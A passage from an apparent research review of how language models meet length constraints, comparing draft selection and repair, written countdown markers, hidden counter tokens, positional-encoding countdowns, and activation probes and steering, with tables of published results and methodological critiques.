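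The formula for independent drafts doesn't apply to revisions, because each revision depends on the previous draft. On the benchmark *Meeseeks* (2025), most models gained more than 50 percentage points between their first and third attempts, with feedback in between, although word counts remained difficult for all of them. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) found that the gains from repair shrank after the third round.

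Revision can also make a draft worse. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) found that a third version of a research report tended to be worse when the second was already fairly good, since a full rewrite can break any part that was right. In verse, a model that shortens a line to fit the margin may lose the rhyme. If a program then returns to the best earlier version, the result is due to selection as well as repair.

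### Do models know how long their own text is?

A model that can measure its own text needs less outside feedback. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, using Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models (4B and 8B). They collected 1,000 summaries of US government reports, each with a random target length between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how many tokens it contained.

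All three models estimated short texts fairly well, but their errors grew strongly with length. The same happened with words and sentences. Control of length also got worse as texts got longer. In Retkowski and Waibel's table, for example, first-draft compliance fell from 84.0% at 100 words to 26.8% at 200. Most of the drafts that missed the 200-word target were probably too short, since summaries for that target averaged 170 words.

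Xiao and colleagues argue that models control length badly because they track it badly. They point out that Llama 3.1 did better with words than with tokens, both at estimating length and at hitting a target. This is suggestive, but three models is a small sample, and estimating the length of a finished text is a different task from keeping count while writing. A model could have a count that affects where it ends a line and still be unable to state it as a number. The texts were also far longer than a line of verse, and errors at 400 tokens are weak evidence about a limit of 20 characters, especially as the models did well on short texts.

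Xiao and colleagues then supplied the missing count. Each time the model finished a sentence, a program paused it, inserted the exact length so far into the text and let it continue. For the government reports, these are the shares of summaries that hit the target, without and with the inserted counts:

| Model | Within 10 tokens | Within 10 words | Exact number of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 11.9% → 21.4% | 8.3% → 38.5% | 16.4% → 47.8% |
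| Qwen3 8B | 15.2% → 58.2% | 6.1% → 47.5% | 35.6% → 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9% → 41.3% | 14.3% → 43.2% | 46.6% → 80.1% |

The improvements were large, and summary quality usually fell only a little. But even with exact counts, every model missed the word target by more than ten words at least half the time. A count of the words so far isn't enough, because the model must also predict how long its next sentence will be and stop at the right point.

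### When training replaces the selector

A developer can also select drafts before the model is released, by generating many, keeping those that meet the constraint and training the model on them. Unlike selection at generation time, this selection ends with training, so any success the trained model has under plain sampling comes from its weights.

Xiao and colleagues did something similar without discarding any answers. When an answer missed the requested length, they changed the request to match the answer to within a few tokens, then trained the model on the corrected pair. On general questions, with no inserted counts, the average error of Qwen3 8B fell from 60 tokens to 24, and the share of answers within ten tokens of the target rose from 9% to 31%. But the share with exactly the right number of sentences fell from 49% to 19%. The model itself got better at meeting token targets, but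 these results don't show how. Training may have improved a running count or only taught the model how long an answer of a given size usually is.

### How to test for selection and repair

The basic control is to sample once from the model and score that first response. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following several instructions at once, comes close to this. It ran seven open-weight models on 300 prompts with their reasoning mode off, and its strict score was based on each response as written. The temperature was 0, so the models always took the most probable token. A second draft would therefore be nearly identical to the first, and redrawing would gain almost nothing. With 300 prompts, the margin of error was about 5.6 percentage points for scores near 45%, which is small enough to distinguish a model that scores 30% from one that scores 94%.

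The researcher needs the model's first draft. If a company runs a selector inside its service, the first response an outsider receives may be the eighth draft. The researcher can avoid this by running the weights directly. Otherwise, the company would have to log and disclose every draft.

The prompt should also forbid corrections, and if the model writes a second version anyway, evaluators should score the first. Under plain sampling, a model can't delete a token once it has been drawn, so a complete record of the raw output, including any hidden reasoning, will contain any repair.

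The first-draft rate can then be compared with the published one. If both are 94%, selection and repair explain almost nothing. If the first-draft rate is 30%, the formula gives the number of drafts that selection alone would need:

n = ln(1 − 0.94) / ln(1 − 0.3) ≈ 8

Suppose the developer says the system generated only two drafts. Choosing between them could then have raised the success rate to about 51% at most, so something else must explain the rest of the increase, perhaps a program that measured the text and returned the result to the model.

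Requiring "one pass" is too imprecise. Xiao and colleagues say their method generates text in one pass, and the model indeed never rewrites anything, but a program keeps inserting the length. The control should therefore also require the model to generate every token after the prompt. The model could still write the count itself.

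## Is the model counting in the text it writes?

A model that writes a single draft, with no filter or outside checker, can still write the count down instead of keeping it in its activations. The reader may never see the numbers, because they can be in a hidden chain of thought or in markers that a program deletes from the answer.

### Why writing the count helps

Suppose a model counts characters, including spaces, as it writes the 20-character line from the earlier sections:

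The 3, cat 7, sat 11, on 14, the 18

To write 18, the model only has to find the 14 it has just written and add four for " the". Each written number becomes input for the next step, so the model can do one long sum as a series of short ones. Without the written numbers, it would have to combine the lengths of all five words in a single step, with the same number of layers however long the line is.

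Counting words is simpler than counting characters, because each word adds one to the tally. Counting characters also requires the length of each word, which isn't given directly in the model's input. The model can spell the line out (T 1, h 2, e 3) so that each step adds one again, but this takes far more tokens.

A model can also count down, writing 17, 13, 9, 6, 2 for the same line, so it doesn't have to look up the limit. After a written 18, " mat" fits if the limit is 30 but not if it is 20, whereas after a written 2 it doesn't fit under any limit.

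### Prompts that make a model count

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, ask the model to write a countdown marker before every word. Their five-word example reads "5 Hello, 4 world! 3 How's 2 everything? 1 Great. 0", with each number in angle brackets. A program then removes the markers and counts the words that remain. In one experiment, they asked for English passages of exactly N words, with N anywhere from 1 to 1,000. These are the shares of passages with exactly the right length for seven of the models:

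| Model | Plain request | Countdown markers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6% | 49.7% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better with a plain request. But the gap is so large that a reader who saw only GPT-4.1's cleaned-up passages would greatly overestimate what it can do without markers.

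Across the models, 87% of the failures were one word short because the model had run a marker together with its word, and only about 4% had markers in the wrong order. So the models could nearly always subtract one from the previous number.

Some of Xie and Lee's other figures need caution. For GPT-4.1 on a set of varied instructions, their text says 96.3% of answers had the exact length with markers, but two of their tables give 74.9%. The tables also show that markers lowered the average quality score for GPT-4.1's answers from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model first wrote a free draft and rewrote it with markers, the score rose to 5.33 and 66.9% of answers had the exact length.

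Xie and Lee chose a marker for every word because they think models can't count even a few words silently. They asked 11 models how many tokens a short sentence contained, and average accuracy fell from at least 95% for one or two words to below 20% for ten. The test may be harsher than it looks, because it asked for "tokens" but took the number of words as the correct answer for English, so a model that counted pieces of words would have been marked wrong. Stating the length of a finished sentence is also a different task from stopping at the right place, as the previous section noted.

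Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025), in *Plan-and-Write*, separate the counting from the final text. In their main prompt, they ask the model to write a draft with one numbered word per line, then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. Six models summarised Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders in 20 to 5,000 words. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average miss fell from 14.1% of the target length with the better of two plain prompts to 8.8% with numbered words. For four of the six models, one of two counting prompts gave the best result. Llama 3.1 70B missed by only 2.7% with a plain prompt, so it did not need either.

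The gains are smaller than Xie and Lee's, perhaps partly because the model has to copy its words again without the numbers. In one of the paper's examples, a 100-word summary came out at 99 words. Akinfaderin and colleagues also tested stories, and the plain prompt did better in five of the six models. This is weak evidence against written counting, however, because in the special prompt they print for stories, they ask for an outline and a controlled expansion, not numbered words.

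### Which part of the task goes wrong?

Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, tried to find out which part of length control causes the errors. They distinguish four possible sources:

- **Identifying:** the model splits the text into words incorrectly.
- **Counting:** it loses track of how many words there are.
- **Planning:** the lengths it assigns to the sections don't add up to the target.
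- **Aligning:** it stops at a point where its own count differs from the target.

To measure identifying errors, researchers had four models number every word of a given text. The final numbers were off by about 12 to 15%. The error almost disappeared when the researchers replaced each word with the letter A, so the models could produce the sequence of numbers but had trouble deciding what to number. To measure counting errors, the researchers had the models write a number only every n words, and the totals became less accurate as n grew. Planning errors were at most 0.33%.

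Yuan and colleagues conclude that counting errors matter most, followed by identifying errors, then aligning errors, and that planning errors matter much less. The order is plausible, but they calculated each share by dividing the total error in proportion to four separately measured errors. That calculation ignores the direction of each error, and two errors could partly cancel if a model skips words when it counts but also stops early. "Planning" here means writing out a budget, such as 60 words for the introduction, which a model can do perfectly without choosing any of its words in advance.

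Their own method, MarkerGen, uses a program to count for the model. Like the program that Xiao and colleagues used, it inserts the exact running length as the model writes, but it counts in words and places the markers at shrinking intervals. For a 200-word target, the markers come after 100, 150 and 175 words, and so on. Frequent markers made the count more accurate but also disturbed the writing and made models stop too early, so the program places most of them near the end.

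On news summaries, MarkerGen cut the average length error of Qwen2.5 7B from 30.3% to 9.9%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 11.1% to 3.2%. These figures are weak evidence of the models' own counting, because MarkerGen combines an outside counter with the repair and selection described in the previous section. The model first plans and writes a free draft, then rewrites it with the counter's totals inserted, and tries again up to a set number of times if the result misses the target length.

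### Counts that the reader never sees

In the methods so far, anyone who saw the raw output would notice the numbers. Two other methods are harder to classify.

Song, Lee and Ko (2025), in *Hansel*, fine-tuned models on texts with special tokens at regular intervals, each encoding the number of words left. When the trained model writes, the researchers supply the first special token, which encodes the target length, and the model generates the later ones. The reader doesn't see these special tokens. This is still written-out counting, because the model can use the count in earlier tokens when it generates later ones, but only someone with the full sequence of tokens would know.

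Song and colleagues also trained a version without the special tokens, which they call Gretel. It received the target length in the prompt and otherwise had the same kind of training, so it is a ready-made control. These are the average errors, in words, for the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 on news summaries:

| Target | Gretel (no counter tokens) | Hansel (counter tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reference summary | 1.56 | 0.39 |
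| 50 words | 1.54 | 0.60 |
| 130 words | 7.38 | 1.00 |

The reference summaries average about 50 words, and none has more than 126. Within that range, Gretel missed the target length by only a word or two without a written count. The hidden tokens helped most at 130 words, where the model could no longer rely on lengths from its training.

Hansel also requires some silent counting, because its tokens normally come every 20 words and the model has to judge when 20 words have passed. When the researchers doubled the interval to 40, the average error for news summaries rose only from 0.39 to 0.49 words. At that interval, a typical 50-word summary contains a stretch of about 40 words with no written update, so the model must rely on some internal estimate of length there. This is hard to reconcile with Xie and Lee's view that a model needs a marker for every word, although their models had no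 training for the task.

A length-difference positional encoding moves the count out of the text altogether. Takase and Okazaki (2019), in *Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length*, introduced it for an earlier type of model. At each step, a program computes how much text remains and adds that information to the numbers the model receives for the current token. Butcher, O’Keefe and Titchener (2024), in *Precise Length Control in Large Language Models*, adapted it to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. If the text should end at position L, the token at position p gets the countdown value i = (L + 1) − p. The program turns i into a list of sines and cosines as long as the token's embedding:

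PE(i, 2k) = sin(i / 10000^(2k/d))

PE(i, 2k+1) = cos(i / 10000^(2k/d))

Here d is the length of the embedding and k is the index of each pair of entries. For each value of i, the program adds a different pattern, suitably scaled, to the embedding. After fine-tuning, the models missed the target length of news summaries by an average of 2.8 tokens (Mistral) and 2.4 tokens (Llama). A version of Mistral fine-tuned with the target in the prompt missed by an average of 24.8 tokens.

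Butcher and colleagues count tokens, but the same method can count characters. *AppTek's Submission to the IWSLT 2022 Isometric Spoken Language Translation Task* (2022) does this to make translations about as long as the original. After each token, the program has to subtract the number of characters in that token, so for the cat line the model would receive 17, 13, 9, 6 and 2 without writing any of these numbers.

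The model has to learn how to use the countdown. Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Ratio Embeddings*, found that a countdown worked much worse for targets above 350 tokens, which were outside the range the model had learned. They replaced it with the fraction of the text already written, and the average error on news summaries fell from 1.6 to 0.5 tokens. A fraction would be less direct for a line limit, though. When 90% of the line is written, a 20-character line has two characters left, too few for " mat", while a 200-character line has 20.

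The methods differ in who computes the count and where it sits:

| Method | Who computes the count | Where the count sits |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown markers | The model | In the answer, until a program removes it |
| Plan-and-Write | The model | In a numbered draft before the answer |
| MarkerGen | A program | In the text, as inserted markers |
| Hansel | The model, after the opening token | In special tokens hidden from the reader |
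| Countdown embedding | A program | In the model's input, outside the text |

A countdown embedding isn't internal tracking in the sense used here. Researchers could probably read the remaining length from the activations of a model that uses one, but only because a program put it there.

### How to test for a written count

Each of the obvious controls blocks one place where a count could be and leaves others open:

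| Control | Counting it blocks | Counting it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the model's reasoning mode | In a chain of thought | In the answer itself |
| Supply the first words of the answer, so the model continues from there | In a preamble or numbered draft | In markers later in the answer |
| Search the raw output for digits, number words and markers | Any count in plain form | In disguised form or in the embeddings |
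| Score the whole output, markers included | In markers that someone would otherwise strip out | In a hidden chain of thought |

Switching off reasoning matters most for models that reason by default. In Xie and Lee's tests with a plain request, the reasoning model o4-mini hit the exact length 41.6% of the time, against 1.9% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. Hidden counting would explain the gap, but so could other differences between the two models. A better comparison is to turn reasoning on and off in the same model. In Qwen3 32B, reasoning raised the rate only from 0.6% to 5.6%, so a model that can write out a count doesn't necessarily do so, or do it well.

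A search of the raw output for numbers can miss a count written without digits. For example, a model could break a trial line into groups of five letters, and four full groups would mark a 20-letter limit. If the search does find numbers, dropping those outputs and scoring the rest would be another form of selection, because those outputs may be the harder cases. It is better to score them as failures or report them separately.

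If the whole output is scored, any counting markers the model writes also count toward the limit. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this scoring for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, so a model that wrote "5 Hello" would have used two words. With the simplest wording, eleven models succeeded 49.5% of the time on average and missed by an average of 0.71 words. They must have come this close by some method other than writing markers in the answer.

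None of the four controls detects the countdown embedding, because it never appears in the output. To rule it out, researchers need to know what program is running and what input it gives the model. Removing the countdown from a model that has learned to use one isn't a clean test either, because Butcher and colleagues found that their models did poorly on some standard question-answering tests without it.

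### What happens if someone falsifies the count?

A model might write out a count without using it, and rely instead on an internal count to determine where the line ends. To test this, a researcher can stop the model partway through, change one written number and let it continue.

The false number has to be believable. The change suggested earlier, from 18 to 12, would make the total go down after 14, and the model might detect the mistake. The researcher could instead change the 11 after "sat" to 8. A model that relies on the written count should then continue "on 11, the 15". That count leaves five characters, so " mat" appears to fit, and the line ends up with 22 characters. A model that relies on the true length should break the line after "the". The test should also work in the other direction. If the 11 becomes 14, the written total reaches 17 after "on", and a model that relies on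 it should end the line there, with only 14 characters used.

With countdown markers, a researcher can measure how much the model relies on the count. In a 50-word passage, suppose the researcher changes the marker 20 to 25. The degree of reliance is:

w = (change in the true length) / (change in the written count)

If the passage grows to 55 words, w is 1 and the ending follows the false count. If it stays at 50, w is 0. At 52 words, w is 0.4, which would suggest that the model combines the written count with something else. The researcher should also run cases in which the program stops the model and puts the correct number back, because the interruption alone might change the ending.

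A low w is easier to interpret than a high one. If the model writes "on 14" straight after the false 8, it must have the true length from another source, either a running internal count or a fresh count of the words on the line. But a model that follows the false number may still have an accurate internal count and override it because it was prompted to rely on the markers. The test measures what the model relies on when a written count is available, so a high w doesn't show that the model would fail without one.

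Several results on length come close to this test. Butcher and colleagues gave the same questions different countdowns, from 10 to 200 tokens, and the answers ended almost exactly where the countdown did. This shows that the countdown controls the ending, but nothing in the prompt contradicted the countdown. Song and colleagues found that one version of Hansel followed its count even when the result made little sense. When asked for an 18-word reply about hotels, it wrote 17 words and then finished with the single word "Any?" To prevent such endings, they trained the model on some texts that continue for a word or so after the counter reaches zero.

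Yuan and colleagues' error ranking supports the same conclusion. When a model stopped, its own count was usually closer to the target than to the true length, as would be expected if it were following a wrong count. But the researchers measured counting errors on texts the models hadn't written, so the comparison is indirect. Together, these results make it likely that models follow a written count. None of the studies replaced a model's written count with a false one, however, so they don't show whether a model would follow a false written count over an accurate internal one.

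### Could the extra tokens help without a count?

Each marker records a number and also gives the model another pass through its layers before the next word. The model might use that extra computation for something other than the written count. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that this is possible by training transformers to solve two algorithmic problems with a row of meaningless dots in place of written reasoning. The models solved problems that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately, but learning to use the dots was difficult and required closely targeted training.

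For length control, the evidence suggests that the content of the count matters more than the extra tokens. Butcher and colleagues' countdown adds no tokens, yet its average error was about a ninth of the error when the target was in the prompt. In Hansel, doubling the interval between counter tokens roughly halves their number but hardly changes the error. Given a plain request, Qwen3 32B produced many extra tokens by reasoning but still missed the exact length more than 94% of the time.

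These comparisons involve different models and tasks, so a direct control is still worthwhile. A researcher could replace every countdown marker with the same meaningless symbol, keeping the number and position of markers unchanged. If the model still hits its target, the numbers weren't necessary. The symbols may still have helped by separating the words or by giving the model extra tokens over which to count internally. In the second case, the model would hold the count in its activations but might not be able to count without the symbols, so a test under plain sampling is still needed.

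### Why "do not count" is not a clean control

The simplest way to prevent written counting is to forbid it in the prompt, but this also changes the prompt in other ways. Zhan and colleagues show how much that can matter. They kept the tasks, targets and scoring the same and varied only the wording of the length requirement. These are the average success rates for nine models:

| Wording | Exactly N words |
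|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

The third wording is entirely positive, yet it scored 18 points lower than the first, perhaps because the number comes at the end. People do not seem to find the wordings so different. All five of the study's annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but that wording scored 12 points lower than the simplest one in a related test with eleven models.

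Akinfaderin and colleagues' two plain prompts differ even less. One uses the phrase "Summarize this document into exactly" N words, and the other uses "Transform" instead of "Summarize". Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed the target length by 14.1% with the first and 26.8% with the second. That difference is larger than the improvement from numbering the words. Their main counting prompt also includes a warning that only exact summaries will be accepted, so some of the improvement may come from that warning.

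If compliance falls by 15 points after a researcher adds "do not count", the model may have relied on written counting, or the extra sentence may have made the length requirement harder to follow. To help separate these explanations, the researcher can test a matched prompt that keeps the length requirement word for word in the same place but uses an equally long, unrelated prohibition, such as "do not use semicolons". Only a larger fall than the semicolon rule causes is evidence that the model needed to write numbers. Using several wordings for each condition would show whether the result depends on one of them.

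Zhan and colleagues also found that wording mattered much less for a range than for an exact count. When they accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, six models succeeded 89.4% of the time with the positive wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording. A maximum line width may therefore be less sensitive to wording than an exact width.

Researchers who run the model themselves can use a mask to block digits and number words without changing the prompt. Unlike the filters discussed earlier, this mask doesn't enforce the line limit, so it can't produce compliance by itself. It works best on subjects that don't call for numbers, because on other subjects it would also change what the model writes about.

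## What does it prove if a constraint can be read from the model's activations?

A language model that meets a formal constraint under plain sampling may be tracking it or may only be following a simpler pattern. To look for tracking, researchers usually start with a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity, such as the number of characters on the line, from the language model's activations.

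### How researchers train and score a probe

For line width, a researcher runs many wrapped texts through the language model, saves the activations at each token and has a program compute the true number of characters since the last newline. The language model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then predicts the count as

ŷ = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one token, and w and b are numbers fitted to the training examples. The researcher scores the probe on held-out texts that were not in its training set. It is important to hold out whole texts, because neighbouring tokens on a line have similar activations and similar counts.

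One common score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss in characters or tokens. Another is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true count, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average count. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On held-out texts, R² can be negative, which means the probe does worse than always predicting the average.

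People often take a good score as support for three claims:

- The information is present in the activations.
- The model computed it in order to meet the constraint.
- The model uses it to choose the next token.

A probe supports only the claim that the information is present. If a probe returns 18 after "The cat sat on the", the activations contain enough information to work out 18. The model may have computed the count as a by-product of something else, and its later layers may ignore it. In the earlier counting experiment, shifting a readable count changed the answers of only three of the six models. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which looks for future events in the activations of models writing stories, likewise notes that information about a later event may be there only because it helps to predict the current word.

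### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

Even the claim that the activations contain a character count needs some protection, because a probe can score well by using something else:

| What the probe may be using | Control |
|---|---|
| The token's position, which rises along with the character count | A predictor that receives only the position |
| A target number stated in the prompt | Widths that were not in the probe's training data |
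| The model's memory of a text and its line breaks | New texts, wrapped at unusual widths |
| Labels that the probe itself has learned | A control task with random labels |
| Information that any network would pass along | The same probe on an untrained model |

For line width, the most serious problem is that a token's position on the line already predicts the character count. Suppose that tokens average four characters with a standard deviation of two, that their lengths are independent, and that each line has 15 tokens. Multiplying a token's position by four then predicts the character count with an R² of about 0.90, without using any token's actual length. A probe with an R² of 0.90 therefore shows only that the activations encode position. An R² of 0.98 would mean the probe explains about four fifths of the remaining variance, which is much better evidence that the activations encode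 the character count.

The researcher can also compare lines with the same number of tokens. If each word is one token, "The cat sat on the" and "Several children played outside yesterday" both have five, but they have 18 and 41 characters. A probe that relies on position would give the same output for both.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model's answer would contain. In one task, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to count down from a given number to zero, so the prompt itself indicated the answer's length. A probe on the prompt was off by 5.3 tokens on average, compared with 150.2 for a constant guess. Another probe predicted how many tokens were left at each point in the answer. It was off by about 4 tokens when the model counted down but by 184 when the model counted up, where a constant guess would have been off by 118.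 This is probably because the number just written in a countdown shows how much is left. Testing the probe only on held-out countdowns would not have revealed the problem.

### Control tasks and their limits

A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word, since they have nothing to do with grammar. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

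selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are the results for ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task, but the neural-network probe could have scored nearly as well by memorising words. Accuracy can also be misleading about where the model holds the information. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

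For line width, a researcher could shuffle token lengths among tokens of similar frequency, so that " cat" might count as nine characters wherever it appears. The probe would then predict the running total of these false lengths. Position helps equally in predicting the true and false totals, so a difference between the probe's scores on the two would indicate that the activations contain information about the real lengths.

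The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard measure, but there are two good objections to it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task for every word in the training set, so the task may be too trivial to resemble real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task's random tags fell substantially when the probed model had random weights. That accuracy therefore depends partly on how clearly the activations identify each word, so low selectivity isn't always the probe's fault.

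The same comparison with random weights is useful for the real task, because an untrained network still passes along information about which tokens it received and where. If a probe recovers the character count just as well from an untrained model, training did not create the representation the probe uses.

### What probes show about the length of text still to come

Merzouk and colleagues combined several of these controls. They gave the models no length limit, so their results concern where an answer will naturally end rather than a formal constraint. But the methods apply equally well to the space left on a line.

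They trained two linear probes. The Completion Length Probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the total length of the answer. The Remaining Count Probe uses the activations at each token of the answer to predict how many tokens are left. They compared the latter with two simpler predictors:

- **Constant median:** always predicts the median number of tokens left.
- **Exact countdown:** takes the Completion Length Probe's estimate and subtracts one for each token written.

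With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the Remaining Count Probe missed by 32.8 tokens on average, against 85.8 for the constant median. This result comes from a single training run and has no countdown figure. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three average errors are available:

| Task | Constant median | Exact countdown | Remaining Count Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
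| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The countdown is the harder baseline to beat because it combines a reasonable first guess with the exact position in the answer. If the first guess is 200 tokens and the answer has 240, the countdown stays 40 tokens too low until it reaches zero. To do better, a probe generally needs information that arises during the answer, such as that the solution is taking longer than expected. The Remaining Count Probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and task, was about equal in two and did worse in five. The probe's large advantage over the constant on MMLU-Pro is therefore no evidence that Llama revises its estimate as it writes.

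Beating the countdown is still not conclusive. If the first guess was 200 tokens and the answer is still running after 250, the countdown predicts that zero tokens remain. A better predictor could learn from the same two numbers that the answer will probably continue for a while. The probe may also be picking up wording. Any reader can tell from a phrase such as "so the answer is" that the end is near, and a predictor trained only on the text so far would show how much of the probe's accuracy such phrases explain.

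Merzouk and colleagues ran this kind of test on the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a simple regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary had an error of 50.5 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the constant prediction and 42.3 for the Completion Length Probe. Length and vocabulary alone were therefore enough to get about half of the probe's improvement over the constant. They also trained copies of the Remaining Count Probe on shuffled labels. These had errors of 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the probe trained on the correct labels in the same run, so the probe is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising labels.

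One of Merzouk and colleagues' results shows how hard it is to rule out that a probe is responding to wording. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" to retract something, the probe's prediction of the number of tokens left rose by 73 on average, compared with a fall of 0.7 at matched positions elsewhere. The model may have represented internally that more work was coming. But "Wait" tends to precede long continuations, so the probe may have learned to predict more tokens whenever that word appears. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't separate these explanations.

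They also tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding or subtracting the probe's direction at layer 24 of Llama varied the average answer length between 155 and 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. They chose this layer and range after trying three layers, and they did not test random directions, so adding almost any direction at that strength might have changed the length. In their words, "Usability is not use". Steering along this direction can control length, but that doesn't show that the model uses the direction in normal operation.

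### Two earlier studies of length

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores, with an R² of up to 0.99, in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*. They had models shorten news sentences and trained a small neural network to predict, from the activations, how many tokens the model had generated so far. That number is the token's position in the summary, so a predictor given only the position would score a perfect 1. The result shows that position is easy to read from early layers, which is unsurprising because the model needs word order. It doesn't show that the model compares its position with a target length.

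Two details support this reading. Prompts that stated the desired length most explicitly did not raise R² overall, and in Phi-3.5-mini the second-layer score fell from 0.96 to 0.73. In Llama 2 13B, however, the most explicit prompt raised the best score for a single hidden unit (one number in the list of activations) from 0.11 to 0.38, so the stated length affected how the model represented position.

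The study's intervention is more informative than its probes. Moon and colleagues multiplied the units that best predicted position by a positive or negative factor. In one example, multiplying ten of these units by 10 shortened Llama 2 13B's summary from seven words to six, and multiplying them by −10 lengthened it to 19. Scaling the ten units that predicted position worst changed nothing. This is a useful control, although those units may have little effect on any behaviour. In models with a newer attention design, such as Llama 3, scaling did not control length effectively until the researchers fine-tuned the models, even though probes on Llama 3 8B had reached 0.98.

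Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested whether probes could predict the length of a model's whole answer from its activations on the prompt, before it had written anything. The predictions correlated strongly with the real lengths, and still correlated, though less accurately, when the probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on another. This makes it less likely that the probes had learned the quirks of one dataset. But some questions call for longer answers in any dataset, so the probes may have been using information about the question rather than a plan for the answer. Dong and colleagues ran no interventions and left the question of causation to future work.

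They also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, and these estimates were far less accurate than the probes' predictions. This fits the earlier point that a model may have length information it can't state. But the comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on the correct lengths and gave the models only instructions or a few examples.

### How tokens limit information about sound

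Rhyme and syllable counts depend on pronunciation, which text-only models have to infer from spelling. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) used linear probes to measure how much models infer about pronunciation. The rhyme test had 200 rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that don't rhyme. The best probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified 79.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best R² for predicting the number of syllables in a word was 0.71.

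As a control, Liao and Shi replaced the activations with random numbers, and accuracy on rhyme fell to about 50%. They needed a control because a linear probe can fit any set of labels when it has thousands of activations per token and only about 320 training pairs. But random numbers contain no information about the word. A stricter test would compare the probe with a predictor that receives only the number of letters, since longer words tend to have more syllables and token embeddings carry information about length.

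One way tokens seem to cause trouble is by being too coarse, with one token covering a whole word. Liao and Shi put slashes between the letters to break words into smaller tokens, and the best rhyme accuracy for Llama 3.1 rose to 85.1%. But the slashes did not reliably help when they asked models directly whether two words rhyme. This is another case where information can be read from the activations without improving the answer.

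Token boundaries can also fall in different places from syllable boundaries. Liao and Shi measure this mismatch as a distance, the share of gaps between letters where one division has a boundary and the other doesn't. "Musical" has the syllables mu-si-cal, and a tokenizer might cut it into mus-ical. The two divisions differ at three of the six gaps, so the distance is 0.5. For Llama 3.1, at 40% of the model's depth, R² for syllable counts was 0.94 for words with a distance of zero and 0.79 for words with a distance above 0.25.

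The 0.94 may be partly due to position. When token and syllable boundaries match exactly, a word has as many tokens as syllables, so the probe can get the syllable count from the number of tokens alone. At the input layer, R² for these words was 0.999 in BERT and 0.945 in GPT-neo, two older models that add position to the embeddings there, but only 0.19 in Llama 3.1, which doesn't. However, it was just 0.03 in GPT-2, which also adds position at the input, so position may not fully explain the result. Liao and Shi describe most of their analyses as correlational. They also probed individual words and word pairs, whereas a model writing a ten-syllable line needs a running total.

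### Testing whether the model uses the information

To find out whether the model uses what a probe can read, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the text. Ablation removes information. If u is a direction of length one that encodes the character count, the researcher replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u

and does the same for each further direction if the count occupies several.

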